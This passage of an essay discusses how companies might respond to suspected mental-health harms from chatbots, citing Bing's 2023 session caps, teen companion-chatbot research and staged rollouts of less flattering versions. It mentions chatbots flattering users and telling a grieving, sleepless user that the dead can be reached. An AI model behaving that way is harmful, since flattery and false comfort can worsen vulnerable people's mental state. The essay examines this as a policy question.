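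When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely in long conversations early in 2023, the company temporarily capped the length of sessions, according to Morrin and colleagues. The cap was easy to impose and reverse, and Microsoft did not have to show that anyone had become ill. A company can also act on grounds other than health statistics. A chatbot that tells a sleepless user that the dead can be reached is giving a bad answer, whatever the rate of psychosis. In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, the medical ethicist Dominic Sisti argues that chatbots are "not value-neutral", and others in the article say that a case like that of the woman with the dead brother raises ethical questions even without proof of cause.

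The case for waiting is strongest when a measure takes away something people rely on. Some users credit chatbots with easing suicidal thoughts. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, some users supported stronger protection for minors but experienced age limits as the loss of a way to cope. They wanted alternatives and time to adjust. One stopped using a service that required a face scan. A safety rule that ends a conversation abruptly may also do harm. Morrin and colleagues note that patients whose psychotherapy ends early tend to do worse, but add that this does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

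Acting on an alarm that later fades is also a risk. According to Harvard University, the wave of patients that John Torous expected never came. A restriction introduced during such a scare might stay in place for years, because if few cases followed, its supporters could say it had worked.

A company can avoid part of this dilemma by introducing a measure in stages. It could make its chatbot less flattering for a randomly chosen half of its users and ask all users the same questions about mood and sleep every month. Half would get the protection at once, and self-selection would not bias the comparison. Because the other half would keep a version that the company suspects of doing harm, an independent board would need to review the results as they came in and extend the change to everyone as soon as the evidence crossed a preset threshold. For a danger as serious as suicide, the company should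 probably skip the comparison and protect everyone immediately.
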